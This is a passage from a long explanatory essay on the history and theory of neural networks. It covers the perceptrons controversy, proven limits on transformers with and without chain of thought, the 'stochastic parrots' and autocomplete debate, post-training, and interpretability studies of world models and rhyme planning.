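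They also could not easily have turned the guess into a theorem. The limits of one perceptron take four lines to prove, but those of a two-layer network of threshold units are still an open research problem. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) proved in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* that a certain extremely hard function of *n* inputs needs at least about *n*^2.5 units in such a network. The best earlier bounds, a decade old, were below *n*². Mathematicians expect the true requirement to be far larger but cannot prove it.

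### How the theorems became a verdict on all neural networks

Papert's description of the book as a weapon comes from the Daily Papert essay, where he retells the history as a mock fairy tale. Minsky and Papert are the huntsmen sent to kill Snow White, who stands for neural networks, and they bring back the heart of a pig as proof. In literal terms, Papert says people read the book as proving the approach dead, when it had shown "something much less than this". He admits that there was some hostility behind the research and that he believed neural networks were wasting money and effort. He also concedes that the book misled readers by suggesting that one-layer perceptrons were the heart of the field.

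He puts most of the blame on AI researchers' habit of looking for one mechanism that would explain all intelligence. People with that aim want to know whether a mechanism is good or bad. Minsky and Papert were asking what perceptrons are good *for*, and their answer included a list of things perceptrons do badly, which these readers took to mean that perceptrons were bad. Competition for funding added to the problem, since by 1969 laboratories were competing for grants and had reason to promise sponsors more than the immediate product.

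The sociologist Mikel Olazaran gives a different explanation in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996). Olazaran argues that the proofs came to be read as a reason to abandon neural networks because of the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Proponents of symbolic AI gained the funding and the positions of authority, and their version of events became the official one.

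Olazaran's doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), describes how scientific controversies end. Scientists can always interpret a result in more than one way, and a controversy ends when one side gathers so much support that the other can no longer compete. Olazaran argues that the losing side's position then weakens over time, as researchers build on the winning view, forget that anyone disputed it and come to see it as obviously true. The neural network dispute interested him because it ended in the late 1960s and then reopened twenty years later.

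Olazaran goes further and argues that technical superiority is the outcome of such a dispute and so can't be its cause. This is hard to accept for the theorems, since no amount of funding would have let a single-layer perceptron compute exclusive-or. It is much more plausible for the extension of those limits to multilayer networks, which nobody had proved, so researchers had to rely on judgment, reputation and the prospects for a grant. An assessor who hears that "everyone knows" a kind of system has a fundamental limit should ask whether that consensus rests on a proof or on considerations like these.

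### Did the book kill the field?

The decline of early neural networks seems to have begun before the book appeared in 1969, contrary to the popular story that the field flourished until then and lost its funding when the book came out. Olazaran places the controversy in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and his thesis covers the crisis of early neural networks before it covers the end of the dispute. Yuxi Liu also writes in the essay *the perceptron controversy* that most researchers left before the book came out, because they had no good way to train several layers and so couldn't scale up their machines.

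Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford, for instance, built a two-layer network called Madaline in the early 1960s, but could train only one layer and fixed the other by hand. Widrow moved to adaptive filters, which use similar mathematics to clean up signals. A neural network group at the Stanford Research Institute turned to Shakey, a robot that planned its actions with symbolic methods. Rosenblatt took up experiments on memory in rats.

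The threshold was the obstacle to training. If a unit's output jumps from 0 to 1, a slight change to a weight in an early layer usually leaves the network's answer the same and occasionally flips it. Small changes therefore don't show a trainer which weights caused an error or which way to move them.

Hardware was a second obstacle. A reader commenting on Liu's essay points out that early computers saved circuitry by reusing one small piece of it for every operation, whereas a network built in special hardware would have needed more silicon than anyone could afford. Papert took a different view in 1988, remarking that the influential new demonstrations all ran on small computers and that researchers could easily have done them in 1970. Both may be right, since small demonstrations needed only a training method, while useful networks also needed much better computers.

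So the book probably discouraged newcomers more than it drove researchers out. Most of those who left lacked a training method. Their failure, like the 30 years that Yudkowsky mentioned, was evidence against neural networks only until somebody removed its cause.

### The revival in 1986 and Papert's reply

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train multilayer networks to do interesting things. Others had found versions of the method earlier, including Paul Werbos in 1974, but few neural network researchers were using it.

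Backpropagation begins by replacing the threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve, so that a slight change to any weight slightly changes the output. The program then works backwards from the error. It calculates how much the error would change if the last layer's inputs changed, uses that to calculate the same thing for the layer before, and continues to the first layer. For a weight *w* that feeds a middle unit with output *h*, the rule of calculus is

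change in error per change in *w* = (change in error per change in *h*) × (change in *h* per change in *w*).

Every weight now has a direction to move in, which is what the 1960s machines lacked. Developers still train neural networks this way.

In one of the first demonstrations, a network learned exclusive-or. Papert discusses this network, which he calls Exor, in his Daily Papert essay. It needed 2,232 training cycles, each using one of the four possible input pairs, or about 558 cycles per pair. Papert writes that people who want to believe in neural networks can be impressed that it learned at all, while those who don't can point to how slowly it learned. He preferred to ask why the task took that many cycles and which other tasks would take more.

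Papert had a partial answer. A network can easily learn to output "yes" for the input "one, zero" or for "zero, one", but learning both in the same network is harder than learning either alone. The book had proved that in some cases the combined task is harder than its parts by an arbitrarily large factor. Papert conceded that the theorem was about perceptrons, but he argued that anyone proposing a new kind of network should show that it escapes the problem before making confident claims for it.

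It is fair to treat a proven limit on perceptrons as a reason to test multilayer networks for the same weakness, and Exor's slow learning was a sign that they might have it. Papert went further. He and Minsky suggested that the new theories might rest on quicksand, because the examples were toys and nobody had shown that performance would hold up at realistic size. He also said that neural networks, like brute-force search programs, "scale very badly". They were right about the evidence available in 1988, but his claim about scaling was a prediction.

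### What Minsky and Papert got right

A two-layer network can easily *compute* parity, but parity is still hard to *learn*. Suppose the correct answer is the parity of some hidden subset of 50 inputs, and the training examples are random. A guess that gets the subset wrong by one input matches the correct answers exactly half the time, the same as a guess that gets it completely wrong. A method that learns by small corrections therefore gets almost no indication of which corrections to make, and there are about 10¹⁵ possible subsets. Someone using the right algebra could find the subset from not many more than 50 examples, so the difficulty lies in the training method. Minsky and Papert were right to ask how many repetitions different tasks need in training.

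They were also right that the early publicity was absurd. In July 1958 *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected Rosenblatt's machine to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. According to *Connectionism & The Perceptron Controversy*, Rosenblatt imagined perceptrons exploring other planets. The actual machine worked on toy character-recognition problems, and an account of its limits was overdue.

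The prediction about scaling was wrong. Networks trained by backpropagation improved as researchers made them larger and gave them more data, and they eventually did things that nobody anticipated in 1988. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists results that an unreleased OpenAI model produced, including a faster method of multiplying large matrices. Researchers still have no complete theory of why scaling works so well. Papert was right to ask for one in 1988, but the lack of a theory was not evidence that scaling would fail.

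### A proven limit on transformers

It is easy to make the same mistake with a modern theorem. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, a neural network architecture in which each layer lets every position in the text gather information from the positions before it. One run through all the layers, called a *pass*, produces one token. Developers fix the number of layers when they build the model, so a longer text gives each layer more to do but doesn't increase the number of operations that can follow one after another within a pass.

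William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that the problems a transformer can solve in one pass all belong to a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that networks of threshold units can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of units that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The theorem assumes that the numbers inside the transformer have about as many digits as it takes to write down a position in the text. A threshold unit is a perceptron, so a transformer that answers in one pass can do no more than a multilayer network of perceptrons of fixed depth.

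TC⁰ contains parity, but it apparently doesn't contain some tasks that people do easily with pencil and paper. One is finding the final arrangement of five cups in a row after a list of shuffles, each of which rearranges all five. A person can go through the list and write down the arrangement after every shuffle. A network with a fixed number of layers can't find the final arrangement for lists of every length unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it. Almost no one believes the two are equal, but the question is open, and none of the 40 headings on theoretical computer science in *OpenAI Math* concerns it.

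Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to a design choice. Transformers process all positions at the same time, which makes it practical to train them on enormous amounts of text, but work done all at once can't depend on a long series of earlier results. Merrill and Sabharwal expect any architecture that developers can scale up in this way to have a similar limit.

### What changes when the model writes its steps down

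The theorem is about one pass. A language model that writes a chain of thought makes a pass for every token, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so it can do what the person with the pencil does. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the power added by the written steps depends on how their number grows with *n*, the length of the input.

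| Steps written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log *n* |
| About *n* | Among other things, everything that a finite-state machine can |
| Up to some fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of *n* |

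A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. The five cups are an example, with their 120 possible arrangements as the states. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer writes down the current state after each symbol, looking up only the previous state and the new symbol, and then takes one more step to give the answer. A similar construction imitates a general-purpose computer, with one written step for each step of the computer. The logarithmic row shows that a very short chain of thought isn't enough. A logarithmic number of steps is only about ten for an input of a thousand symbols, and Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem where so few would help.

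Li and colleagues reached a similar result under different assumptions. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), they showed that writing out steps lets a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results also assume an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which positions gather information, and small changes to the standard design. The limits in the table hold with or without those changes. More importantly, the positive results establish that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal warn that training may not find them. Similarly, a two-layer network can compute parity but struggles to learn it.

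### Cups, with and without the chain

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested transformers with and without written steps on a task much like the cups. The task used the 60 arrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, so a random guess is right 1.67% of the time. Small four-layer transformers trained to write the running arrangement after every shuffle got every answer right on lists of up to 128 shuffles. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%.

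They also trained transformers to answer without writing anything first. These did well on short lists and failed on longer ones. Extra layers only raised the maximum, from about 8 shuffles with two layers to about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. The theorem applies as inputs grow without limit, so it doesn't rule out success at any particular length. A large model with many layers may do all the serial work of a modest task in a single pass.

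The researchers then gave a version of the task in words to Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model that writes a chain of thought. It got 62% right with four shuffles and 29% with eight. Without its chain, it got no more than 3% right at any length. The chain clearly accounted for most of the model's correct answers, but the model still fell far short of the perfect accuracy that Merrill and Sabharwal's construction allows.

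Results on mathematics problems were more mixed. Replacing the chain with filler lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 82 percentage points on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. On MATH-500, an easier set, four models lost between 52 and 60 points but still solved between 13% and 33% of the problems, and the largest model solved the most. The problems they still solved evidently needed little serial work. Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain made almost no difference, since the model could still find the sentence with the answer. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered scores as much as erasing the chain.

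### Quoting the wrong theorem

Suppose an assessor has to judge whether a new language model could find its way through a large computer network while keeping track of what it has changed on each machine. The assessor remembers reading that transformers can't simulate finite-state machines and concludes that the model will lose track. If the model writes a chain of thought or keeps notes, the assessor is making the same mistake as readers of *Perceptrons*. The theorem is correct and the model is a transformer, but the proof assumes a fixed number of passes, and the model can make more by writing more.

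It would be just as wrong to infer from the result about P that the model *will* keep track. Qwen3-32B failed at eight shuffles even though no theorem ruled out success. Training may not have produced the right weights, the developer may cap the length of the chain, or the model may make a mistake on one step in a thousand and carry it forward, which is the worry behind Yann LeCun's argument from accumulating errors. Once the assessor has established that the one-pass theorem doesn't apply, they still need to measure these possible causes of failure and test what the model can do.

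To decide which theorem applies, the assessor needs to find out how many times the system runs before it answers, whether that number can grow with the task, and whether each run can use the previous run's output. Knowing that the system is a transformer or that it uses extra tokens isn't enough. Filler tokens with fixed content, He and colleagues point out, add no serial steps, because the model can process them all in one pass. Some models feed internal numbers back into themselves instead of writing text, and others draft a whole passage and revise it several times. If the number of rounds is fixed in advance, the one-pass limit still covers these models. If it grows with the input, the rounds can add serial steps as a chain of thought does.

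Sometimes the old limit still holds. He and colleagues give the example of Jev, a transformer released in 2026 that returns its answer in one pass without writing anything first. Assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no training could make it reliable at following arbitrarily long lists of shuffles. Its developer intends it for jobs such as classifying messages and routing requests, which one pass should be able to handle, so the limit matters little to a buyer who wants it for those jobs.

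## Separating how a model is trained from what it does: language models and autocomplete

The *autocomplete comparison* is the claim that a language model is essentially the word predictor on a phone keyboard, with the limits that implies. Unlike the limits on perceptrons and transformers, it has no definition that an assessor can look up, and people who make it seldom say which part of a language model they mean. The third step is therefore to ask them. They might mean the training objective, which is the score that training tries to improve; the mechanism, which is the calculation that the trained weights carry out; or the product that a customer uses, with its later training, tools and settings. The comparison can be true of the objective but false of the mechanism and the product.

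### A predictor made from three sentences

The simplest autocomplete program counts how often each word follows another. Suppose its training text is "the cat sat on the mat", "the dog sat on the rug" and "the cat saw the dog". The word "the" appears six times and is followed by "cat" twice, so the program gives "cat" a one in three chance of coming after "the". It uses only probabilities calculated this way to predict the next word.

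| After this word | Next word and its probability |
|---|---|
| the | cat 1/3, dog 1/3, mat 1/6, rug 1/6 |
| cat | sat 1/2, saw 1/2 |
| dog | sat 1/2, end of sentence 1/2 |
| sat | on 1 |
| on, saw | the 1 |
| mat, rug | end of sentence 1 |

To write a sentence, the program starts with "the", picks the next word according to the probabilities, goes to the row for that word and repeats. It can produce "the cat sat on the dog", a sentence it has never read, with a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 × 1 × 1 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/36. Even this crude program writes new sentences, so a new sentence from a language model is not evidence against the autocomplete comparison.

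The program can't write "the dog saw the cat" because the pair "dog saw" never occurred in the three sentences, so its probability is zero. A person who had read those sentences would see that cats and dogs do much the same things in them. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, points out that a counting model treats words as unrelated symbols, so it finds nothing in common between "Anna likes cats" and "Lily loves dogs".

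The program also keeps track of only the last word. Programs called n-gram models count longer sequences, but their tables soon become impossible to fill. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five words. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) mentions an English table with 1.8 trillion entries, which covers almost none of them.

### The training loss

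A language model's first training uses a penalty. At each position in a text, the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and takes minus the logarithm of it. Averaged over a text of *T* tokens, the penalty is

*L* = −(1/*T*) × [ln *p*(*x*₁) + ln *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + ln *p*(*x*_T | *x*₁, …, *x*_T₋₁)]

where *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) is the probability the model gives to the second token after reading the first, and so on. This average is the *loss*. If the model gave the right token a probability of 1, the penalty is 0. A probability of 1/2 costs 0.69, and a probability of 1/100 costs 4.6.

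The same formula can score the word-pair table. In the sentence "the cat sat on the mat", after the opening "the", the loss is ln 3 for "cat", ln 2 for "sat", ln 6 for "mat" and zero for the rest, which averages 0.60 over the six predictions. No program that looks only at the previous word can reach a lower loss on those three sentences than the counts give. So the table and a language model have the same output format, a probability for each possible next word, and they can share an objective.

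The formula scores the probability *p* but doesn't specify how to calculate it, and the table and the language model do this differently. Using the table means looking up a row. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and its layers adjust each list according to the rest of the text. "Cat" and "dog" can end up with similar lists, so what the model learns about one carries over to the other.

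People who overlook this tend to misunderstand how a language model works. The essay *In defense of stochastic parrots* describes a model that records each wrong guess in a "statistical word ledger", a sort of small database. The essay acknowledges that this description is too simple. It fits the word-pair table fairly well, but a language model keeps no ledger. Each correction changes weights that the model also uses for its other predictions. Comparing a language model to phone autocomplete doesn't settle how it works either, because many phone keyboards now run small neural networks.

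### Why the objective does not fix the method

Suppose the training text contains many lines like "48 + 27 = 75". A network can lower its loss on these lines equally well by memorising them or by learning to add, but only a network that has learned to add will do well on sums it has never seen.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues showed both methods appearing in one small network. They trained it on about 30% of the 12,769 possible sums in clock arithmetic with 113 hours. At first the network memorised the training sums and got most of the others wrong. After much more training on the same sums, it got the others right too. The researchers examined the weights and found that the network was turning the numbers into angles and combining them with trigonometric identities. The training objective, which included a penalty on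 large weights, stayed the same throughout.

The blogger Scott Alexander argues for separating how a system is trained from what it does in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum isn't thinking about either. According to one influential theory, the brain also learns by predicting its next sensory input, and people don't take this to mean that humans can't really do arithmetic.

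Alexander's best example is a study by the AI company Anthropic of how its model Claude predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width. A line break is a token, so predicting one is next-token prediction. The study found that Claude represents the number of characters so far in a line as a position on a curve that winds through six dimensions. It makes comparisons by rotating such curves, not by using a table of which words tend to come before line breaks.

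The argument shows that learning by predicting doesn't mean a model's only method is looking up what usually comes next. Alexander also says that what training builds in people and in AI systems looks like "good, normal thinking". The training objective can't establish that either, so this comparison with a different older system, the human brain, needs its own evidence.

The opposite mistake is to think that a short training program shows how the trained model works. Today in Tabs' *A.I. Isn't People* rejects the view that nobody fully understands language models, because the programmer Andrej Karpathy wrote a working one in 200 lines of Python. Those lines specify an architecture and an objective. They would be the same for a network that memorises sums and a network that adds, because the two differ in their weights, which are learned in training.

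### What "stochastic parrots" meant in 2021

The best-known form of the autocomplete comparison comes from a paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues on whether language models had become too big. Much of the paper concerns the resources and data used in training. They cite an estimate that one training procedure, including an automated search for a good design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. They also argue that text scraped from the web overrepresents the views of people with more power, and that developers were collecting more of it than they could document.

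The parrot appears in a section on why readers take generated text to be meaningful. The argument is that language pairs form with meaning, but the training text contains only form, so a language model has no access to meaning and no intention to communicate. On this view, readers supply the meaning themselves, because people interpret all fluent text as if somebody meant it. The paper illustrates the harm with the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his "good morning" into a call to attack.

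Bender and colleagues famously defined a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, which is a claim about its mechanism. They had some evidence for it, since other researchers had removed accidental clues from language tests and found that models had been relying on them. But they also grouped n-gram models with transformers because engineers train both to predict strings, and they wrote that the systems differ in how much data they use and how far their influence can reach. This grouping is based on the training objective and doesn't allow for a difference in mechanism.

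A forum post, *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, says that the phrase "stochastic parrots" really described n-gram models and that its authors made a reasonable mistake in applying it to newer ones. This is a little unfair to them, because the paper that introduced the phrase contrasts the two kinds of model. It notes that n-gram models usually look back five words or fewer, while transformers can stay on topic for paragraphs. Its authors knew that the models differed but thought the differences had no bearing on meaning.

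Whether they were right depends partly on what meaning is. Borchmann replies that people learn most words through their connections with other words, so a system that has mastered how "justice" relates to "law", "fairness" and "crime" has most of what matters. An assessor doesn't have to settle this, because a model without "meaning" in Bender's sense might still write working code, and the paper doesn't prove that it couldn't.

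### How the phrase outgrew the paper

Emily Bender looked back on the phrase in an interview, *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025). In late 2020, most language models were components of larger systems. A speech recogniser, for example, proposed several transcriptions and used a language model to pick the most likely one. Bender recalls feeling "on thin ice" when she warned about generated text, because few people were using language models to generate text at the time.

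The phrase "stochastic parrot" caught on as chatbots became popular, and the American Dialect Society chose it as the AI-related word of the year for 2023. According to Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab*, it spread particularly among people who wanted to play down what ChatGPT could do. It began as a warning about costs, data and credulous readers, but became a short way of saying that the technology had little potential.

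Careless readers are not entirely to blame for this. Bender dislikes the use of "stochastic parrot" as an insult, but when interviewers offered a choice between a proud pirate queen whose parrot is out doing its work and an ornithologist trying to recapture an invasive species, Bender chose the pirate queen. Bender also said in 2024 that a chatbot is always working with "what's a likely next word" and that anything true it says is true by chance. This claim about finished products is much stronger than the 2021 paper needed, and it leaves out what developers do after the initial training.

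### From predicting text to answering questions

In June 2025 the writer Tyler Austin Harper argued in The Atlantic that language models don't think, but write by making "statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". A blog post, *AI and the man behind the curtain*, quoted the passage and called this kind of description an oversimplification that still captures the essential point.

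The journalist Kelsey Piper disagreed in a 2026 article for The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, and tried a language model that only continues text. She used the base version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Given "who was the president in 1880", GPT-2 continued the words as if they came from a history book, adding "and the first president ever to resign under fire", which is invented, instead of naming Rutherford B. Hayes. When Piper added "answer in iambic pentameter", it treated the instruction as more text to continue and moved on to the letters of a Mrs. Taylor. A current chatbot given the same request produced a verse beginning with Hayes.

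Post-training accounts for much of that difference. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes the usual stages. Developers first train the model on questions paired with good answers. The model is still learning to predict text, but text that somebody chose as an example. Developers then use *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. In one version, people rank the model's replies, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and its predictions serve as the scores. In another, a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code runs.

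Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. If β sets the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of such training has a simple form:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

Suppose the old model gives the correct reply to some question 1% of the time. A correct reply scores 1, any other reply scores 0, and β is 0.1. The correct reply's probability is then multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, the new model gives the correct reply 99.6% of the time. If the old probability had been one in a trillion, the same training would have raised it only to about one in 45 million.

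### What Piper and the critics each get right

A reader replied below Piper's article that language models are next-token predictors at every stage, that later training only shifts the distribution, and that almost all the information is already in the base model. The formula above supports part of this, because the old probability is still a factor in it. But shifting the distribution can turn a system that nearly always fails into one that nearly always succeeds.

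Reinforcement learning also changes what the probabilities mean. In a base model, a 30% probability for a token is an estimate of how often that token follows such a passage in text. After reinforcement learning, the probability reflects which choices earned high scores and no longer estimates frequencies in any body of text. Harper's sentence is therefore accurate about the output format and the first stage of training, but wrong about how ChatGPT came to choose its words.

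Piper also overstates the case by writing that almost all the intelligent behaviour of AI systems comes from work done after initial training. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, as Piper acknowledges, so the demonstration changed both the model's size and its training. Larger base models do better. Bender and colleagues reproduce an example in which GPT-3, given a question about a Russian mercenary group, continued with a series of relevant questions and answers. A fairer test would compare the same model before and after post-training.

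Kempt and Lavie draw the line in much the same place as Piper. They think the parrot was an apt metaphor for models with only their first training, but that it no longer fits *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. They still expect these models to be brittle because they lack experience of the world. That expectation is plausible, but deciding where parroting stops from the training stage alone is risky, since Nanda's network learned to add without any post-training.

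### The same model in a different product

Post-training changes a model's weights, but developers can also change what a product does without changing them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) gives the example of GeneGPT, which let a language model query genetics databases. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The model still produced one token after another, but some of those tokens formed database queries, and the results became part of the text it read next.

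The way people use a model can also hide what it is able to do. In a 2024 trial that Lin cites, GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, but doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than those without it. A later trial used the same cases but had the doctor and the model assess each case independently before the model combined the two assessments. The doctors' accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. Someone who saw only the 2-point gain might have attributed it to the limits of word prediction, when much of the problem was how the doctors and the model worked together.

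Piper's other argument is also about products. While Piper was writing the article, Claude was modifying a video game on the same computer, and it found and fixed a crash from a screenshot of the error message. The reader who objected had used Claude through a different tool to add a feature to a program, and spent so long looking for its bugs that the work took about as long as it would have without Claude. Both stories are believable, and they don't contradict each other because the tools and tasks were different, but neither is much evidence about the mechanism.

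### A board inside a game predictor

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out which mechanism it has learned, and they mainly use two methods. A *probe* is a small separate program used to read a fact from the network's internal numbers. In an *intervention*, researchers change those numbers and check whether the output changes. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, while an intervention can show that the network uses it.

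An early and influential case is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues described in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a small transformer to predict the next move in millions of games of Othello, a board game in which players capture lines of each other's discs. Each game was a sequence of random legal moves, written as a list of squares. Nobody gave the network the rules or told it there was a board. It learned to propose legal moves with an error rate of about 0.01%.

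To test whether the network had memorised sequences of moves, the researchers withheld from its training all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. The network did almost as well on those games. Using probes, the researchers could tell from the network's internal numbers whether each square was empty, black or white, with an error rate of about 1.7%. When they altered the numbers that represented a disc, as if turning it over, the network's proposed moves changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have led to it.

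So training on next-token prediction alone had produced a working record of something the text never showed. Such training doesn't always produce a good record. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. The models nearly always gave legal turns, so a test of ordinary routes would have missed their faults. The street map implied by their answers contained impossible streets, and their directions got much worse when the researchers forced detours.

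### A rhyme chosen in advance

Board games are much simpler than language. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a stand-in for part of the network out of 30 million *features*, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to something a person can name, such as "Texas" or "words that rhyme with it". They used the stand-in to guess which features led to an answer, then tested the guess by suppressing or adding those features in the real model.

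In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could have answered correctly just by associating "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin". The researchers found this shortcut in the model, along with a two-step route from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

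In another test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it wrote a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The team had originally guessed that Claude wrote word by word without much forethought and looked for a rhyme at the end, according to Anthropic's plain-language summary. When the researchers suppressed those features and added one for "green", the most likely last word changed. The same intervention at other positions had no effect.

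Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they found planned words in only about half of the poems. Their features may have missed some plans, or the model may sometimes not plan. The examples still refute the claim that a next-token predictor *cannot* prepare a word in advance, since one clear case is enough, but they don't show how often models do so.

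### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Several teams looked for the same thing in models that anyone can download. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models of different sizes. At the end of a couplet's first line, they turned down the features for that line's rhyme and turned up those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In the larger models (8 to 14 billion weights), the second line switched to the new rhyme.

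They then tested whether these models also chose the middle of the line to suit the new ending. They took lines written under the intervention, removed the last word and had the model complete them without any intervention. The model returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The models had evidently done little to fit the middle of the line to the new rhyme, whereas a person who has decided to end on "light" usually steers the sentence towards it.

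Maar and colleagues report something closer to steering in *What's the plan?* (2026). When they pushed the model Gemma2 9B towards rhymes in "-ight", it was likely to change its wording from the middle of the line onward, which made the new ending sound natural.

Researchers can find a plan inside a model without finding that the model uses it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested three families of models at more than ten sizes. Probes could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. But when the researchers intervened, they found that only the largest Gemma model they tested, with 27 billion weights, depended on that information.

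The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), in which Jacopin tried to reproduce Anthropic's result in four base models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Interventions worked only at the last token before the rhyme, where they directly affect the next word. When Jacopin added a feature for a rhyme word at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples and did not change the rhyme. Jacopin also replaced everything the model had computed at the line break with the corresponding numbers from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

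That is how one would expect autocomplete to behave. Jacopin doesn't think the result refutes Anthropic's, because the models were at least hundreds of times smaller, the available features were far coarser, and the method of finding them favoured features that write a word over features that plan one. But the whole-state replacement avoids the last two problems and also found almost nothing, so these small models probably improvise.

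Knowing that all these models learned to predict the next token is not enough to tell which of them plan. Even within the Qwen-3 family, where the architecture and initial training objective are much the same, the larger models responded to the intervention and the smaller ones largely did not. The experiments show a model preparing a rhyme several words ahead, which does not establish that it can keep to a plan for a week's work.

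### The strongest case for the comparison

Nearly all language models still produce one token at a time. Most of what a model knows about the world also comes from its initial training, which post-training then builds on. Lin's account of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that declines to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests, illustrates this. Some groups got it to answer by training it on uncensored replies, while others edited or removed the weights most associated with the censorship. Changing the weights in this second way doesn't add any historical facts, so the model must already have learned them.

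Borchmann defends the statistical view more boldly. Training does push a model's predictions towards the frequencies in its data, and Borchmann argues that this is why models are good at language, because frequency of use also shapes grammar in people. If so, "it's just statistics" is true but isn't a reason to dismiss the models.

The best evidence that the training objective affects what a model does comes from *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by Thomas McCoy and colleagues. They reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where that should be irrelevant. One of their tasks was to decode a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "stay" becomes "fgnl". A few lines of code can decode every message correctly, however odd the message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly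 when the answer was a likely sequence of words, and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. For a coded message *c* and a possible answer *a*,

*P*(*a* | *c*) ∝ *P*(*c* | *a*) × *P*(*a*)

The first factor is how well the answer fits the code, and the second is how probable the answer is as text. With a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. Suppose instead that the decoding is noisy and the right answer fits only 20 times as well as a wrong one, while the wrong one is 50 times as common in ordinary writing. The wrong answer is then favored by 50 to 20. If the right answer fitted 1,000 times as well, the right answer would be favored by 20 to 1.

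On this account, better decoding should shrink the effect but not necessarily remove it. McCoy and colleagues found roughly this when they tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, in 2024. It decoded 92% of the messages with the most probable answers and 47% of those with the least probable ones, and it tended to write more before giving an improbable answer. Several generations of models have followed o1, so an assessor should run the test on the current one rather than assume that the gap has closed or remains.

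McCoy and colleagues, like people who compare language models to autocomplete, argued from the training objective to the behaviour. Their argument was better because they named a cause, derived a specific prediction from it and tested that prediction while holding the task constant. The tendency they found gives an assessor good reason to check a model's work more carefully when the right answer would look strange, such as an unusual dosage or a contract clause that reverses the standard wording. It doesn't show that a model can't produce such an answer, since even GPT-4 decoded some of the improbable messages and o1 decoded nearly half.

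### Sorting the slogans

Lin's 2026 paper arranges the common slogans about language models in a table. For each one it lists what the slogan gets right and which distinction it blurs. In condensed form:

| Slogan | What it gets right | What it blurs |
|---|---|---|
| "Just autocomplete", "stochastic parrots" | Base models learn by predicting the next token | The training objective and the system in use |
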